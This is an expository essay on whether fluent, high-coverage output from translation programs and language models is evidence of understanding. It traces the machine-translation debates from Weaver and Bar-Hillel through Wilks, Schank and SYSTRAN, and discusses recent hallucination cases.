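# Whether fluent, full-coverage output from a language system is evidence of understanding

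## The question and the terms it needs

Programs that translate, summarise or answer questions now return readable prose for almost anything a user types. Linguists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such output is evidence that a program understands text. The dispute began over machine translation, where systems that handled a wide range of text with shallow analysis competed with narrower systems built to represent meaning. It has since moved to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The disagreement is over whether a system works from a representation of what the text is about, or can produce the same output from regularities in the wording alone.

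A Google Translate example from July 2018 shows why the question is hard to avoid. Users found that typing "dog" 19 times and translating it from Maori into English produced a prophecy. It began with the Doomsday Clock and ended with "we are increasingly approaching the end times and Jesus' return", according to Motherboard, Vice's technology site. The Next Web's *Google Translate glitch predicts the second coming of Christ* (2018) carried the same text. A Google spokesperson said that nonsense input had produced nonsense output, but this does not explain why the output took the form of prose.

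People who write a readable English version of a foreign text have nearly always understood the original, so it is natural to infer the same of a machine. In *Electric sheep* (2017), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, Geoffrey Pullum wrote that he thought users were mistaken to imagine that a translation system does roughly what a translator does and so makes a translator's mistakes, such as choosing the wrong dictionary sense or missing an idiom. In one example, 18 repetitions of a two-character Thai sequence produced "This is how it is supposed to be", and the output stayed the same up to 24 repetitions but changed at the 25th.

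Alexander Rush, a Harvard computer scientist whom Motherboard consulted, offered the rival explanation. The system learns from examples that nearly all look like human language, and its training pushes it to produce more of the same at all costs. Feed it something very unlike those examples and the result will be "still fluent, but not at all connected to the input". (Why scripture? Another researcher thought it possible that Google had used religious texts such as the Bible to train the system in languages like Maori, which have less translated text to learn from. Google would not say.)

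Mark Liberman, who wrote the Language Log post, noted that output like the prophecy most likely comes from inputs far outside the training data. He added that a filter for improbable input would stop most of it, though he would not bet on ordinary-looking sentences being safe. The prophecy shows that a system can produce fluent English when there is nothing to understand, but it doesn't show how the same system handled normal sentences.

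Language models have produced similar cases. In April 2025 users discovered that Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of its search results, would explain made-up sayings. Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* reported that "You can't lick a badger twice" was explained as meaning that you can't deceive someone a second time. The programmer Simon Willison got an equally confident explanation of a saying about a swan that won't prevent a hurricane. These cases are harder to interpret than the prophecy because both sides can cite them. The badger explanation fits the words, and a person asked to guess the meaning might well propose the same one, so a believer in machine understanding can cite it as evidence. But the system was wrong to treat the saying as real, and a sceptic can point to its readiness to explain anything.

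### Terms for outputs and terms for what lies behind them

*Coverage* is the share of possible inputs for which a system gives an output (*response coverage*) or a correct one (*correct coverage*). The two can differ widely. In *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026) tested commercial systems on pandemic-related sentences in 36 languages. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, supported all 36, but its translations into English passed the team's usability threshold for only ten of the languages that an aid organisation had marked as priorities. That threshold is based on overlap with human translations, which is a rough measure. The team counted four kinds of output as failures to translate: a blank, a statement that the model cannot do the task, the wrong language, or a repeated string. The dog prophecy is none of these, so it would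 count as a translation.

*Fluency* is how well an output reads as text in its language, whether or not its content is right. The prophecy's closing clause is fluent, but the earlier phrase "three minutes at twelve" is less so. *Adequacy* is how well an output conveys the right content, which in translation means the content of the source. In *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) point out that a reader can largely judge fluency from the output alone but needs the source to judge adequacy. Their example is the sentence "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", which leaves unclear whose proposal it was. A translation that makes it Mohan's may read perfectly and still add something the source lacks. When there is no source text, as when a user asks a factual question, adequacy is judged against the facts.

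Fluent output without adequacy is called *hallucination*, a term that now covers false statements by chatbots generally. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces the term's original use to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source. The problem persists in translations by language models, where *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) finds perfectly fluent passages that are only partly detached from the source and therefore harder to catch.

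Two further terms concern what a system works from. *Surface structure* is the words of a text, their order and their patterns of co-occurrence. (Noam Chomsky gave the phrase a narrower technical sense in the theory of grammar.) For example, "end times" tends to appear near "Jesus", a pattern that a program can record by counting. A *conceptual representation* is an internal state that stands for the things, events and relations a text is about, independently of its wording. The sentence about Ravi and Mohan has one surface structure but fits two conceptual representations, one in which Ravi's proposal has failed and one in which Mohan's has. Either could equally represent the same report in Hindi. A classical school in cognitive science holds that the mind reasons by manipulating such representations, which it calls symbols.

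A *shallow method* produces output from surface structure without any conceptual representation. The term describes how the system works internally and implies nothing about the quality of its output. Coverage, fluency and adequacy are properties of the output, and bilingual judges can measure them.

### How a language model produces text

A *language model* is a system trained to assign probabilities to the next word or word fragment, and people generate text with it by running it repeatedly. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe the steps in *Understanding Large Language Models*. The software first cuts the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces each with a number. The model maps each number to a vector, a list of values adjusted during training. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers,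 in which an operation called attention adds information from earlier text to each token's vector. If "baseball" came earlier, for example, the vector for "bat" may lose its animal features. A final step turns the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

The probabilities come from training on vast amounts of text, mostly from the internet, with the sole objective of predicting the next token. Developers then train the model further on examples of properly followed instructions and on human ratings of its replies. "Reasoning" models also learn to generate intermediate tokens before the reply.

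This design makes high response coverage almost automatic. The final step gives every token a probability whatever the input, so the system always has something to output, and even a refusal is text that later training has made likely. Fluency is close to being the training target. Google's translation system of 2018 was an older kind of neural network, trained on pairs of texts, but Rush's remark applies to it for the same reason. The design and training objective do not settle whether a model also forms conceptual representations. A system that kept track of who owns which proposal might predict the next word of a story better than one that did not, and Keller and Eisenmann warn against concluding from the simple objective that a model can only have memorised patterns.

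### Performance as understanding, and performance as evidence of it

The remaining term is "understanding". Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, separate two claims that discussions of AI often conflate. The first is that understanding consists in good performance. The second is that good performance is evidence of understanding, which is something beyond the performance.

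They illustrate the difference with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP reads the answer from a table of distances observed at particular times, and is right on 83% of the inputs in one test. EQUATION computes d = 0.5 × g × t², where t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared; for two seconds, this gives 19.6 metres. It scores 76% on the same test because the formula leaves out air friction, which affected the real falls recorded in the table.

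Two scientists agree on all of this. Dr Benchmark thinks the score is at least part of what understanding is, and concludes that LOOK-UP has the deeper understanding of falling objects. Dr Decode treats the score as indirect evidence and looks at how each program reaches its answers. She ranks EQUATION higher because it contains the relation between time and distance, which is at best implicit in LOOK-UP's table. Running the same test again would not change either scientist's mind. Well-known earlier versions of the puzzle include John Searle's room, where a man follows a rule book to answer messages in a language he cannot read, and Ned Block's machine, which converses from stored tables.

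*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes much of the dispute over whether current systems understand to different assumptions about what understanding requires. It also acknowledges that clarifying the concepts cannot by itself show whether a given system satisfies them.

Dr Benchmark's position is one of several *ability-based accounts*, on which understanding consists in what a system can do. Defenders of these accounts disagree about which abilities matter. Candidates include using a word appropriately in varied contexts, an idea that derives from Ludwig Wittgenstein, and answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different. An ability-based account need not favour LOOK-UP, though. When asked about 2.5 seconds, a time with no entry in the table, EQUATION returns 30.6 metres while LOOK-UP fails, so anyone who counts performance on new cases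 can rank EQUATION higher without examining how either program works.

On these accounts, it is hard to know how far to generalise from the cases observed. If EQUATION does well on objects in a vacuum, it may understand falling objects in general, or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum. Scores can also overstate an ability, particularly when developers have tuned a system to the test. Even if understanding is an ability, then, a test result is only evidence of it, because the ability extends beyond the cases anyone has tried.

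On *model-based accounts*, the family Dr Decode belongs to, understanding consists in having the right internal representations or procedures. For a system that handles text, the obvious candidate is a conceptual representation. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher quoted in *Beyond World Models* (2025), reasons this way. He concedes that there is no agreed scientific test of understanding, but holds that language models build complex enough models of the world to understand it "to some extent".

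Supporters of such accounts have to say which internal properties count and how to detect them, and many of the available methods are indirect and sometimes unreliable. A representation can also be idle, meaning present but not used. If a scan showed Newton's law of gravitation encoded in the brain of someone who constantly misapplied it, few people would say that person understood the law. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) requires an internal model to track patterns in its target and the system to be able to use those patterns for prediction. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) holds that a model has understanding in a particular case if "sound circuitry", meaning internal machinery suited to the task, produces and controls the output. Both proposals move some way toward ability-based accounts, since an idle representation no longer qualifies.

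Either kind of account can include extra conditions. The first that Chen and colleagues discuss is the right causal history. On this view, an image classifier's "class 949" is about strawberries only because people built that class from photographs of strawberries. Similarly, suppose an AI therapist has come to know a patient called Alex, but conversations with a different Alex would have left it in exactly the same internal state. Many would still say that it understands the first Alex and not the second. History also complicates the falling-objects example, because if LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, it has a direct connection to real falls, though that connection may be too narrow to count as understanding gravity.

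The other possible condition is conscious experience. When a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter, "You don't know what love is," she means that the girl has not experienced it, and the girl could not learn it from a dictionary. Even if the mother is right, the experience might only be the way to acquire the right internal model, and not the understanding itself. Researchers also have no accepted way to measure experience, so this condition is hard to apply to a machine.

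On any account of understanding, the question "does S understand T?" has no definite answer until someone specifies both S and T. S could be language models as a class, one trained model, that model with access to the internet, or the model together with the person prompting it, and evidence about one of these may not apply to another. A product name may not identify S either, because the system behind the name can change. After Motherboard sent Google an example of the strange translations, that translation disappeared from the service. Bansal and colleagues scored Google's Somali-to-English translations for overlap with human versions, and the scores out of 100 were 57.5 in 2023, 37.1 in 2025 and 59.4 in 2026.

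T must be specified with the same care. "Language" might mean word meanings, English syntax, or the events that a particular text describes, and a system could handle syntax well without representing those events at all. Understanding can also come in degrees. On a model-based account, a system that contained Newton's laws would understand planetary motion more deeply than one that contained only Kepler's, because Kepler's laws follow from Newton's. On an ability-based account, the system that handles the wider range of cases understands more deeply.

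## Surface structure and conceptual representation in early machine translation

Translation was the first language task that researchers tried to automate on a large scale, and it became the first test of whether a program has to understand a text to process it. The idea of machine translation drew heavily on wartime codebreaking. Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation developed it in a memorandum, *Translation* (1949), which opens with a story about a mathematician who enciphered a Turkish message of about 100 words. A colleague recovered the text without knowing Turkish or even that the message was in Turkish. Weaver guessed that the method relied on the frequencies and patterns of letters, and he wondered whether a computer could translate a Russian article by treating it as English in code. He had raised this in 1947 with the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought the boundaries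 of words in different languages were too vague for any such scheme.

The codebreaker recovered the Turkish correctly from patterns alone, but he could not have said what it meant. A translation also has to be adequate, which bilingual readers can check, and there were plenty of texts to test programs on. Winograd (1973), whose own program answered questions about a few toy blocks, called machine translation the only attempt to handle large portions of language data, but added that its methods had soon proved inadequate. The work was also well funded for a while. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), a survey by the Jerusalem logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, estimates that the equivalent of three people worked on the problem full-time in 1952. By the end of 1958 the number had grown to between 200 and 250, at a cost of about three million dollars that year.

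### Weaver's mask and Bar-Hillel's pen

Weaver asked his readers to imagine looking at a book through a mask with a hole one word wide. They could not tell whether "fast" meant "rapid" or "motionless". If the hole also showed N words on either side, a large enough N would make the meaning of the middle word clear, since anyone who has read the whole of a well-written book knows what its middle word means. The practical question was the smallest N that would give the right meaning in a tolerable share of cases. Weaver thought N might be zero in mathematics but would have to be larger in a subject such as sociology.

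Weaver saw that a program could not simply store every phrase with its translation. In his letters to Wiener he had considered a vocabulary of 2,000 words, which gives four million two-word combinations. If the program reads each word with two words on either side, the phrases are five words long, and there are 2,000⁵, or 32 quadrillion, of them. A program would therefore need a general way to get from neighbouring words to meanings, and Weaver left open what it might be. He considered "perfect" translation almost surely unattainable and hoped for methods with a known rate of error.

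Bar-Hillel's reply, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), relies on a children's story. Little John looks for his toy box and finds it, which makes him very happy. The story gives the location in the sentence "The box was in the pen". Bar-Hillel assumed for simplicity that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing instrument and an enclosure where small children play.

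Bar-Hillel's first premise is that any reader who knows enough English takes "pen" to mean a playpen, so the sentence has a correct translation. His second is that readers can do this because they know a toy box is too big to fit inside a writing pen and small enough to fit inside a playpen. His third is that neither a dictionary nor the surrounding words supply this knowledge. Weaver's claim about N words holds for intelligent readers, who use what they know about boxes and pens, but Bar-Hillel accused Weaver of extending it to computers without an argument.

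A program might still succeed by association, choosing the sense of "pen" that usually goes with the words around it. Bar-Hillel countered this with two sentences. In "The pen was in the inkstand", association with ink correctly gives the French word *plume*, a writing pen. In "The inkstand was in the pen", it gives *plume* again, which is wrong. The two sentences contain the same words, so a method that ignores word order cannot distinguish them.

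When Bar-Hillel made this argument to colleagues, they asked why not just give the machine the missing knowledge. He replied that it would then need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical" because the facts people know are in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on.

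This last step is the weakest. As Bar-Hillel said, people do not store the endless facts about the chairs but infer them when needed, and he allowed that a machine might do the same. Any program that can compare two numbers can work out that eight is less than nine. The obstacle was that nobody had a serious proposal for getting a machine to draw the right inference when a person would, not that the facts are infinite. That was a fair description of research in 1960, but he used it to support a conclusion about every "existing or imaginable program".

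Bar-Hillel was more cautious about how much the argument mattered in practice. He did not know how often such sentences occur, and accepted that a whole scientific article might contain none. But a system said to match a human translator has to get them right when they do occur, so he wanted a human editor to go over the output. He also preferred a machine that gave the editor several renderings of a doubtful word to one that always printed the most likely rendering. Always printing the most likely rendering would produce smooth text with few signs that anything was wrong, and he called this low quality in a "misleading and soothing disguise".

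Margaret Masterman of the Cambridge Language Research Unit had already answered an earlier version of the argument in *Fictitious Sentences in Language* (1959). She claimed that English speakers who hear "The box was in the pen" do not understand it, and she considered it a trick made by reversing the common sentence "The pen is in the box". She argued that a fair counter-example would have to come from a real text, with at least a page of context, and that a machine could then use the recurring wording in that text. To illustrate this, she wrote a mock lecture by a child psychiatrist in which John's mother puts his box in the play-pen and John later fills the pen with household objects, including the inkstand. A program that listed the most frequent words and phrases would pick out "pen", "play-pen" and "in the pen". Once a thesaurus had settled the meaning of the phrase at its first appearance,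 the program could translate it the same way throughout.

The counting part of this procedure is a shallow method, and it might well work on Masterman's passage. But she wrote the passage herself, after failing to persuade anyone else to do it, and it contains the word "play-pen", which Bar-Hillel's story leaves out. The example supports Weaver, because it shows how a longer text can state what a reader of a shorter one has to supply. It does less to refute Bar-Hillel, because his premise was about the sentence in its story, and the story is only four short sentences long.

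### Three designs for a translation program

Designers of translation systems had to decide how far to analyse a text before producing anything in the other language. *Methods of Linguistic Analysis in Machine Translation* (Hutchins, 1984) distinguishes direct, transfer and interlingual designs. The differences are easiest to see in a single sentence, such as this one from *Contemporary Perspectives in Machine Translation* (Johnson, 1984): *La bonne porte toujours une robe noire*, "The maid always wears a black dress".

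A *direct* system translates French words into English words with as little analysis as possible. It looks up each word in a bilingual dictionary, which offers "good" or "maid" for *bonne*, "door" or "wears" for *porte*, and "always" or "still" for *toujours*. Rules that look at adjacent words then choose among the options and adjust the order, so that *robe noire* becomes "black dress". But *la bonne porte* is also a valid phrase by itself, so the result may be "The good door always a black dress". Johnson argues that no local rule can prevent this in principle. We can tell that *porte* is a verb because the sentence needs one and has no other candidate, and any number of adverbs may stand between *porte* and the dress. The rules in early systems were very local. A famous 1954 demonstration by Georgetown University and IBM used 250 Russian words and six rules, which kept or reversed word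 order, chose a translation by looking at the next or previous word, or omitted or inserted a word.

A *transfer* system works in three stages. It first analyses the sentence by French grammar, grouping the words into a noun phrase (*la bonne*), a verb, an adverb and a second noun phrase. A transfer stage then turns this structure into an English one. *Bonne*, which the first stage identified as a noun, becomes "maid", the verb *porter* becomes "wear" because its object is a garment, and "always" moves in front of the verb. The last stage adds the English endings and outputs the sentence.

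An *interlingual* system has only two stages. The first analyzes the French into an interlingua, a representation of meaning that belongs to no language. For this sentence, the interlingua might record an act of wearing, a maid who does it, a black dress she wears, and the fact that she always does so. The second stage produces English from this record, and with other rules it could produce Russian.

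The French verb *porter*, which can mean "wear" or "carry", shows the extra work that deeper analysis requires. A transfer system from French into Italian might never have to determine which is meant, because Italian *portare* also covers both. The distinction matters only when the target is a language like English. An interlingual system has to make the distinction during analysis, whatever the target. Hutchins makes the same point with the English verb "know", which French divides between *connaître* and *savoir*.

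Weaver had also hoped for something like an interlingua. He compared speakers of different languages to people in tall closed towers who shout across to one another, when they could walk down to a basement that all the towers share. (Researchers now look for a shared representation of this kind inside neural language models.) In practice, an interlingua was hard to build and not always a good place to translate from. Hutchins reports that CETA, a system developed in Grenoble along these lines, lost track of which noun had been the grammatical subject and whether the original sentence was passive. A representation that is independent of wording discards such details, and a translator often needs some of them.

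Only the interlingual design aims at a conceptual representation, although all three designs can involve structure that linguists call "deep". In "The texts were translated by a computer", the grammatical subject is "texts", but the *deep subject* is "computer", because the computer does the translating. Even SYSTRAN, a direct system and among the most successful of its time, identified deep subjects. A program can do this without representing anything about computers except that "computer" is a noun in a certain position.

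### Bar-Hillel and Minsky

American funding for translation research dwindled after 1966, when a report for the National Academy of Sciences found no immediate prospect of useful machine translation. According to Johnson, many of the researchers moved into neighbouring fields such as artificial intelligence. Yngve (1955) had called word-for-word translations "surprisingly good", even though readers had to guess which of several alternatives was right. But by 1964 he was already writing that translation had reached a "semantic barrier" and would be adequate only when the machine could "understand" its text.

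Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, argued in 1968 that translation needed a system that contained formalised human knowledge and could be said to understand. Three years later, Bar-Hillel wrote that almost everyone now accepted the need for understanding "in an appropriate sense". Both remarks appear in *Five Generations of MT*, a later version of *Machine Translation and Artificial Intelligence* (1979) by Yorick Wilks, who had built an English-French system at Stanford. The 1979 paper points out that the two men agreed about what translation requires but drew opposite conclusions. Bar-Hillel thought high-quality machine translation was impossible because nobody could formalise everyday knowledge, while Minsky thought the task was now defined and artificial intelligence researchers should work on it.

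They disagreed about whether knowledge can be written down in a form that a machine can use. The translations of the time could not settle this, because the systems in wide use did not attempt it. *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge* describes the change of direction that followed. It quotes Minsky and Seymour Papert, who in 1974 contrasted a "power" strategy of seeking faster computers or better general methods of search and deduction with a strategy of relying on knowledge. Minsky (1974) also argued that theories of common sense had used pieces that were too small. He proposed larger structures called *frames*, each describing a stereotyped situation, with slots for the details and instructions for what to do when expectations fail. In a later article, Minsky estimated that the knowledge linked to our most common words amounts to millions of units. This is a rough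 guess, and it covers only what we know about language, but it treats the size of the encyclopedia as something one can estimate.

Wilks illustrates frames with a shopper, John, who puts soap in his basket and a bar of chocolate in his pocket. At the cash desk John turns red and says, "I didn't mean to take it." To translate this into a language where soap and chocolate have different genders, a translator has to know which one "it" refers to. A general rule that shoppers put goods into containers is not enough, because a pocket is also a container. The frame has to specify a basket or a cart.

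Some researchers rejected the premise that Minsky and Bar-Hillel shared. In *An Artificial Intelligence Approach to Machine Translation* (1972), Wilks put the burden of proof on those who thought that translation needs knowledge of the real world in any strong sense. His example was the word "is", which a translator into French can render as *est* without deciding, as a logician must, whether it expresses identity, set membership or set inclusion. Johnson likewise held that the central problem in technical translation is disambiguation, and that those who demand understanding have missed the point.

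Wilks's example works because English and French happen to be vague in the same place, as French and Italian are with *porter* and *portare*. Where two languages are not vague in the same place, the system has to disambiguate, and the question of whether it needs to understand the text returns. Johnson gives the example "The pebble hit the window and it smashed". The French words for pebble and window have different genders, so he says the system must "know" which of the two is likely to break. Although he puts "know" in quotation marks, some part of the program still has to work out which one that is.

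### Scripts, and a story that has none

Roger Schank of Yale tried to supply the knowledge in two layers. The lower layer is a small set of *conceptual primitives*, basic actions from which a program builds the meanings of verbs in any language. PTRANS stands for physically moving something, ATRANS for transferring possession and MTRANS for passing on information. "Walked into", "entered" and their French equivalents all become PTRANS, so the record of an event doesn't depend on the verb used to report it.

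The upper layer consists of *scripts*, frames for familiar sequences of events. Schank's restaurant script lists the roles (customer, waitress, chef, cashier) and the scenes. In the first scene, the customer enters (PTRANS), finds a table, goes to it and sits down. In the second, the customer receives a menu (ATRANS), looks at it, decides, and tells the waitress the order (MTRANS). The later scenes cover eating and leaving. A program by Schank's students took a short story about a restaurant, filled in the missing steps from the script, and produced a longer story in several languages. Scripts also help with unknown words. If a program's dictionary lacks "scampi", it can infer from the script that the scampi in "John ordered scampi" is food.

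Carbonell and others at Yale used the method for translation. Their program read a simple report in which a car swerves off Route 69 and strikes a tree, and a passenger dies. It matched the report against a script for vehicle accidents and recorded the crash as one structured object, the car, propelling itself against another, the tree. It recorded the death as a change in someone's health from normal to minus ten. The program then generated Russian and Spanish versions. Hutchins objects that these are not true translations, because the representation summarizes the report's content and, by design, omits how it was worded. The output can be evidence that the program retained what happened in the crash and still fail as a translation.

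Wilks's more basic objection was to the claim, which he saw behind scripts and frames, that people understand a story by seeing how far it follows the stereotypical story of its kind. To challenge it, he made up a frame for a male puberty rite in an imaginary culture, with an elder, helpers, ritual incisions and a rule that the rite stops if the crowd behaves badly. In the story he wrote to go with it, a boy's mother accidentally touches his arm during the rite, and "The crowd drew back in horror." Readers see at once that she should not have touched him. Wilks argued that they cannot have got this from a script, because they have no script for the rite.

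Wilks's alternative to frames was a simple general rule that when people show alarm, somebody has probably done something bad. A Martian with this rule and the vocabulary could follow the story. Defenders of frames replied that a program would need too many such rules to search through, and Wilks answered that frames have a search problem too. If someone stops at a supermarket on the way home from the cinema before going to Luigi's restaurant, the program has to decide which script to use and when to stop using it. He considered the matter unsettled.

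One could also argue that his readers had a general frame for solemn ceremonies at which people must do things properly. That would defend the idea of frames, but it would make them much vaguer than a list of steps in a restaurant. The objection applies only to scripts anyway. Wilks's rule about alarm applies to people and what they do, whatever words the story uses for them, so his Martian would also be using a conceptual representation.

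### Wilks's solution and an ink cartridge

Wilks's own system represented word meanings as *formulas* built from primitives such as MAN (any human being), STUFF (substances) and THING. A formula could include *preferences*, which stated what usually goes with a word without excluding anything else. The program kept whichever candidate representation satisfied the most preferences. The formula for "drink" preferred an animate subject and a liquid object, so in "The adder drinks water" the program took "adder" to mean the snake rather than the adding machine. In "My car drinks gasoline", it accepted the car as the drinker because nothing animate was available. The system also used inference rules that hold only most of the time, such as that people who are shot at tend to fall.

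Wilks then applied the method to Bar-Hillel's sentence. The program cuts it into "the box was" and "in the pen", identifies "in" as expressing containment, and joins the parts into a new statement, *box in pen*, with one version for each sense of "pen". The formulas for a playpen and a writing pen both describe something that encloses, preferably children for the playpen and a liquid for the writing pen. An inference rule that if X encloses Y, then Y is in X connects these formulas to the sentence. The program then selects the sense whose preference the box comes closer to satisfying. A child is a MAN and a box is a THING, and in Wilks's scheme humans count as things while substances do not. The program therefore selects the playpen, because the box is more like a child than like ink.

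The solution also handles the reversed sentence, since an inkstand is a THING as well. It uses no rule made specially for pens, and Wilks thought this better than a scale of sizes on which boxes might score 4, writing pens 2 and playpens 5. The last step is somewhat loose, though, because the box never satisfies the preference for children. All humans are things, but that does not make a box a human. The box only comes closer to satisfying this preference than the one for liquids. Wilks also gives the derivation on paper, asking the reader to imagine the process at work.

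This sentence, which is not in Wilks's paper, was made up to test the rule: "The ink cartridge was in the pen." A cartridge is a solid object, so its formula has THING at its head. By the same reasoning, it is more like a child than a liquid, so the rule interprets "pen" as a playpen, while nearly every reader would take it to mean a writing pen.

The rule represents what kind of thing each object is but not how big it is, and adding sizes would not be enough to prevent the failure. If a cartridge scores 1 on the scale that Wilks rejected, it fits into either pen. A reader decides between them by also knowing that cartridges are made to go inside writing pens. The table compares the methods, with an inkstand given a size of 3.

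| Sentence | Word association | Wilks's preferences | Size scale | Most readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The box was in the pen | playpen, if "toy" is nearby | playpen | playpen | playpen |
| The inkstand was in the pen | writing pen | playpen | playpen | playpen |
| The ink cartridge was in the pen | writing pen | playpen | either | writing pen |

For the cartridge, the shallowest method in the table gives the right answer and Wilks's gives the wrong one. His formulas are conceptual representations by any reasonable standard, since they stand for things and relations and serve for French as well as English. A method can therefore be deep, in the sense that it works from a representation of things, and still leave out a property needed to interpret a particular sentence. The correct answer about the box does not reveal the omission, because the kind of object and its size happen to favor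 the same sense of "pen".

Wilks could repair the rule by adding cartridges to the preferred contents of writing pens, but he would then have to add springs and refills too. Bar-Hillel had predicted that any ad hoc procedure would prove futile "in the next example". Wilks agreed that nobody could represent all the knowledge in the universe, and he was not trying to meet Bar-Hillel's standard in full. He claimed only that general principles like preference could relieve some pressing difficulties in translation.

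Readers themselves may not go by size, though Bar-Hillel assumed they do. Someone might choose the playpen because toy boxes and playpens both belong in a nursery. The inkstand example is a better test, since association there leads to the wrong reading. Wilks raised a similar doubt about another of Bar-Hillel's examples, the phrase "slow neutrons and protons", where only a reader who knows some physics can tell whether the protons are slow too. A program could get this right with a dictionary note about which particles can be slow. If Bar-Hillel called the note ad hoc, Wilks would ask how he knew that people don't use just such a note to understand the phrase.

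Wilks was less comfortable with "Time flies like an arrow". According to legend, early grammar programs found ten or more structures for it, including a command to time some flies and a statement about what a kind of fly likes. Preferences do not help much, because things that fly are normally birds or planes, which makes time a poor candidate, while flies can be timed. A program with this knowledge might well choose the command. He drew the "melancholy conclusion" that people may get the sentence right by looking it up in a list of stored clichés, where it is paired with the interpretation that time seems to pass quickly.

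If he was right, a correct reading of the sentence is poor evidence that a person or a program analyzed it, because a list with one entry would produce the same reading. The stored entry pairs the words with a meaning, so someone who uses it may still understand the sentence's point about time. But people must have more than a list, because English speakers easily understand "The afternoon crawled like a snail", which is probably on nobody's list.

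## Coverage, or having an answer for every input

In the 1970s, the programs researchers built to understand text could translate very little of it, while a commercial program whose makers saw little value in linguistic theory could translate a great deal. In *Time flies like an arrow*, Wilks (1977) compared these two kinds of project and a third, and argued that they could not all be right about what translation requires.

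The commercial program was SYSTRAN. Its makers had carried on with what Wilks called "brute force" methods, assuming that early machine translation had failed because of poor computers and software rather than a lack of theory. The third project, METEO, came from the University of Montreal and used a grammar with a semantic component, as linguists recommended. According to Wilks, it was meant to translate Canadian official documents but ended up translating weather reports. The programs built to understand were small pilot systems from artificial intelligence laboratories. *Semantics and World Knowledge in MT* describes Wilks's own, which translated paragraphs of English into French using an interlingua and inference rules.

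On 12 June 1975, SYSTRAN translated 30,000 words of Russian into English at the University of Zurich, in front of Swiss professors and military officers. The text was new to the program, and the university had chosen the computer. Wilks described the translation as successful and thought the demonstration was far more solid than earlier public demonstrations, though perhaps not conclusive. He did not report an error rate or explain how anyone had judged the output.

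He nevertheless saw SYSTRAN as a challenge both to linguists, who held that a translation program needs a proper theory of syntax and semantics, and to artificial intelligence researchers, who held that it needs formalised knowledge of the world. SYSTRAN's makers had ignored both demands and had produced far more translated text than either group. Wilks (1993), in *Developments in MT Research in the US*, reported that IBM's purely statistical system had still not equalled SYSTRAN.

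Someone who thinks translation requires world knowledge could answer that SYSTRAN succeeded only on sentences that can be translated without it. That answer is hard to assess without knowing how SYSTRAN worked and how common the sentences that need world knowledge are.

### What SYSTRAN did with a sentence

The company did not disclose the details of the 1975 program. A later English–French version is better documented, because the European Commission developed it for its own use and Ian Pigott, who worked there, described it at a conference. Pigott (1987), in *Systran Machine Translation Processing as an Example of Natural Language Understanding*, followed an 86-word sentence through ten steps.

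The program first used the page layout to find where the sentence began and ended. It joined fixed phrases such as "bears witness" into single units and looked up each word in a dictionary of well over 100,000 entries. Thirty-five words in this sentence could be more than one part of speech. "Like", for example, can be a preposition or a verb. Rules that tested the surrounding words settled these cases. The program then divided the sentence into clauses and went over them four times, linking adjectives to nouns and verbs to subjects. This analysis produced what Pigott called a deep structural representation, which identifies who does what even in a passive sentence. After completing the analysis, the program chose French words, inflected them and put them in order.

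Two details of SYSTRAN's translation show what kind of information it used. The sentence mentions "the Commission of the European Communities, the Xerox Corporation and General Motors of Canada". Grammar alone allows a reading in which the Commission also belongs to Xerox. SYSTRAN avoided this reading because its dictionary marked the main noun in each name as an organisation, so the program treated the names as items in a list. In the phrase "met the five basic criteria", a dictionary rule replaced *rencontrer*, the usual French for "meet", with *répondre à* because the object was "criteria".

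SYSTRAN therefore did much more than substitute one word for another. The label "organisation" resembles the categories in Wilks's formulas, since it classifies what a word refers to. But the rule for "criteria" only pairs words with words, and neither decision required a record of what it means to satisfy a criterion.

Pigott claimed that SYSTRAN understood language well enough to translate it, though he did not claim that it had anything like world knowledge. He argued that human translators can manage without much of it too, since they can translate nuclear research reports without having mastered relativity. But a translator who knows no physics still knows that a toy box won't fit into a fountain pen, and Bar-Hillel thought a machine would lack this kind of everyday knowledge. Pigott also chose the example himself and acknowledged that not every sentence came out so well.

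It is unclear how much the deep-structure stage contributed to the translations. Wilks (1989), in *More advanced machine translation?*, proposed that "Successful MT systems rarely work with the theory they claim to", and gave SYSTRAN as an example. He attributed its success to good software engineering and some odd devices that had no basis in linguistic theory. One way to find out would be to switch off the deep-structure stage and see how much worse the translations became.

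Wilks (1992) held in *Traditions in the Evaluation of MT* that virtually any theory, however silly, can be the basis of some effective machine translation. He contrasted this with aviation, where an aircraft designed on a wrong theory will not fly. If he was right, a program's good translations are weak evidence for the theory its designers held, even if they held that no theory was needed.

### Coverage of which inputs?

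A system can have high response coverage and very low correct coverage. When the Commission began work on English–French SYSTRAN in 1976, the program could already turn English documents into something like French. But *Current Systran Developments at the EC Commission* (Pigott, 1986) reports that people who saw the raw output "almost invariably ridiculed" it, and that most of the translators on the original team left within two or three months.

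Correct coverage also depends on which inputs one counts. Thouin (1982), in *The METEO System*, reported that Canada's weather translators handled about 18,000 words a day. They submitted 11,000 of these to METEO, which translated about 80% of them without human help. That was only about half of the office's work and almost none of what people write in English. METEO's success also depended partly on the choice of documents, because it processed only certain kinds of forecast, while people translated general synopses and ice warnings.

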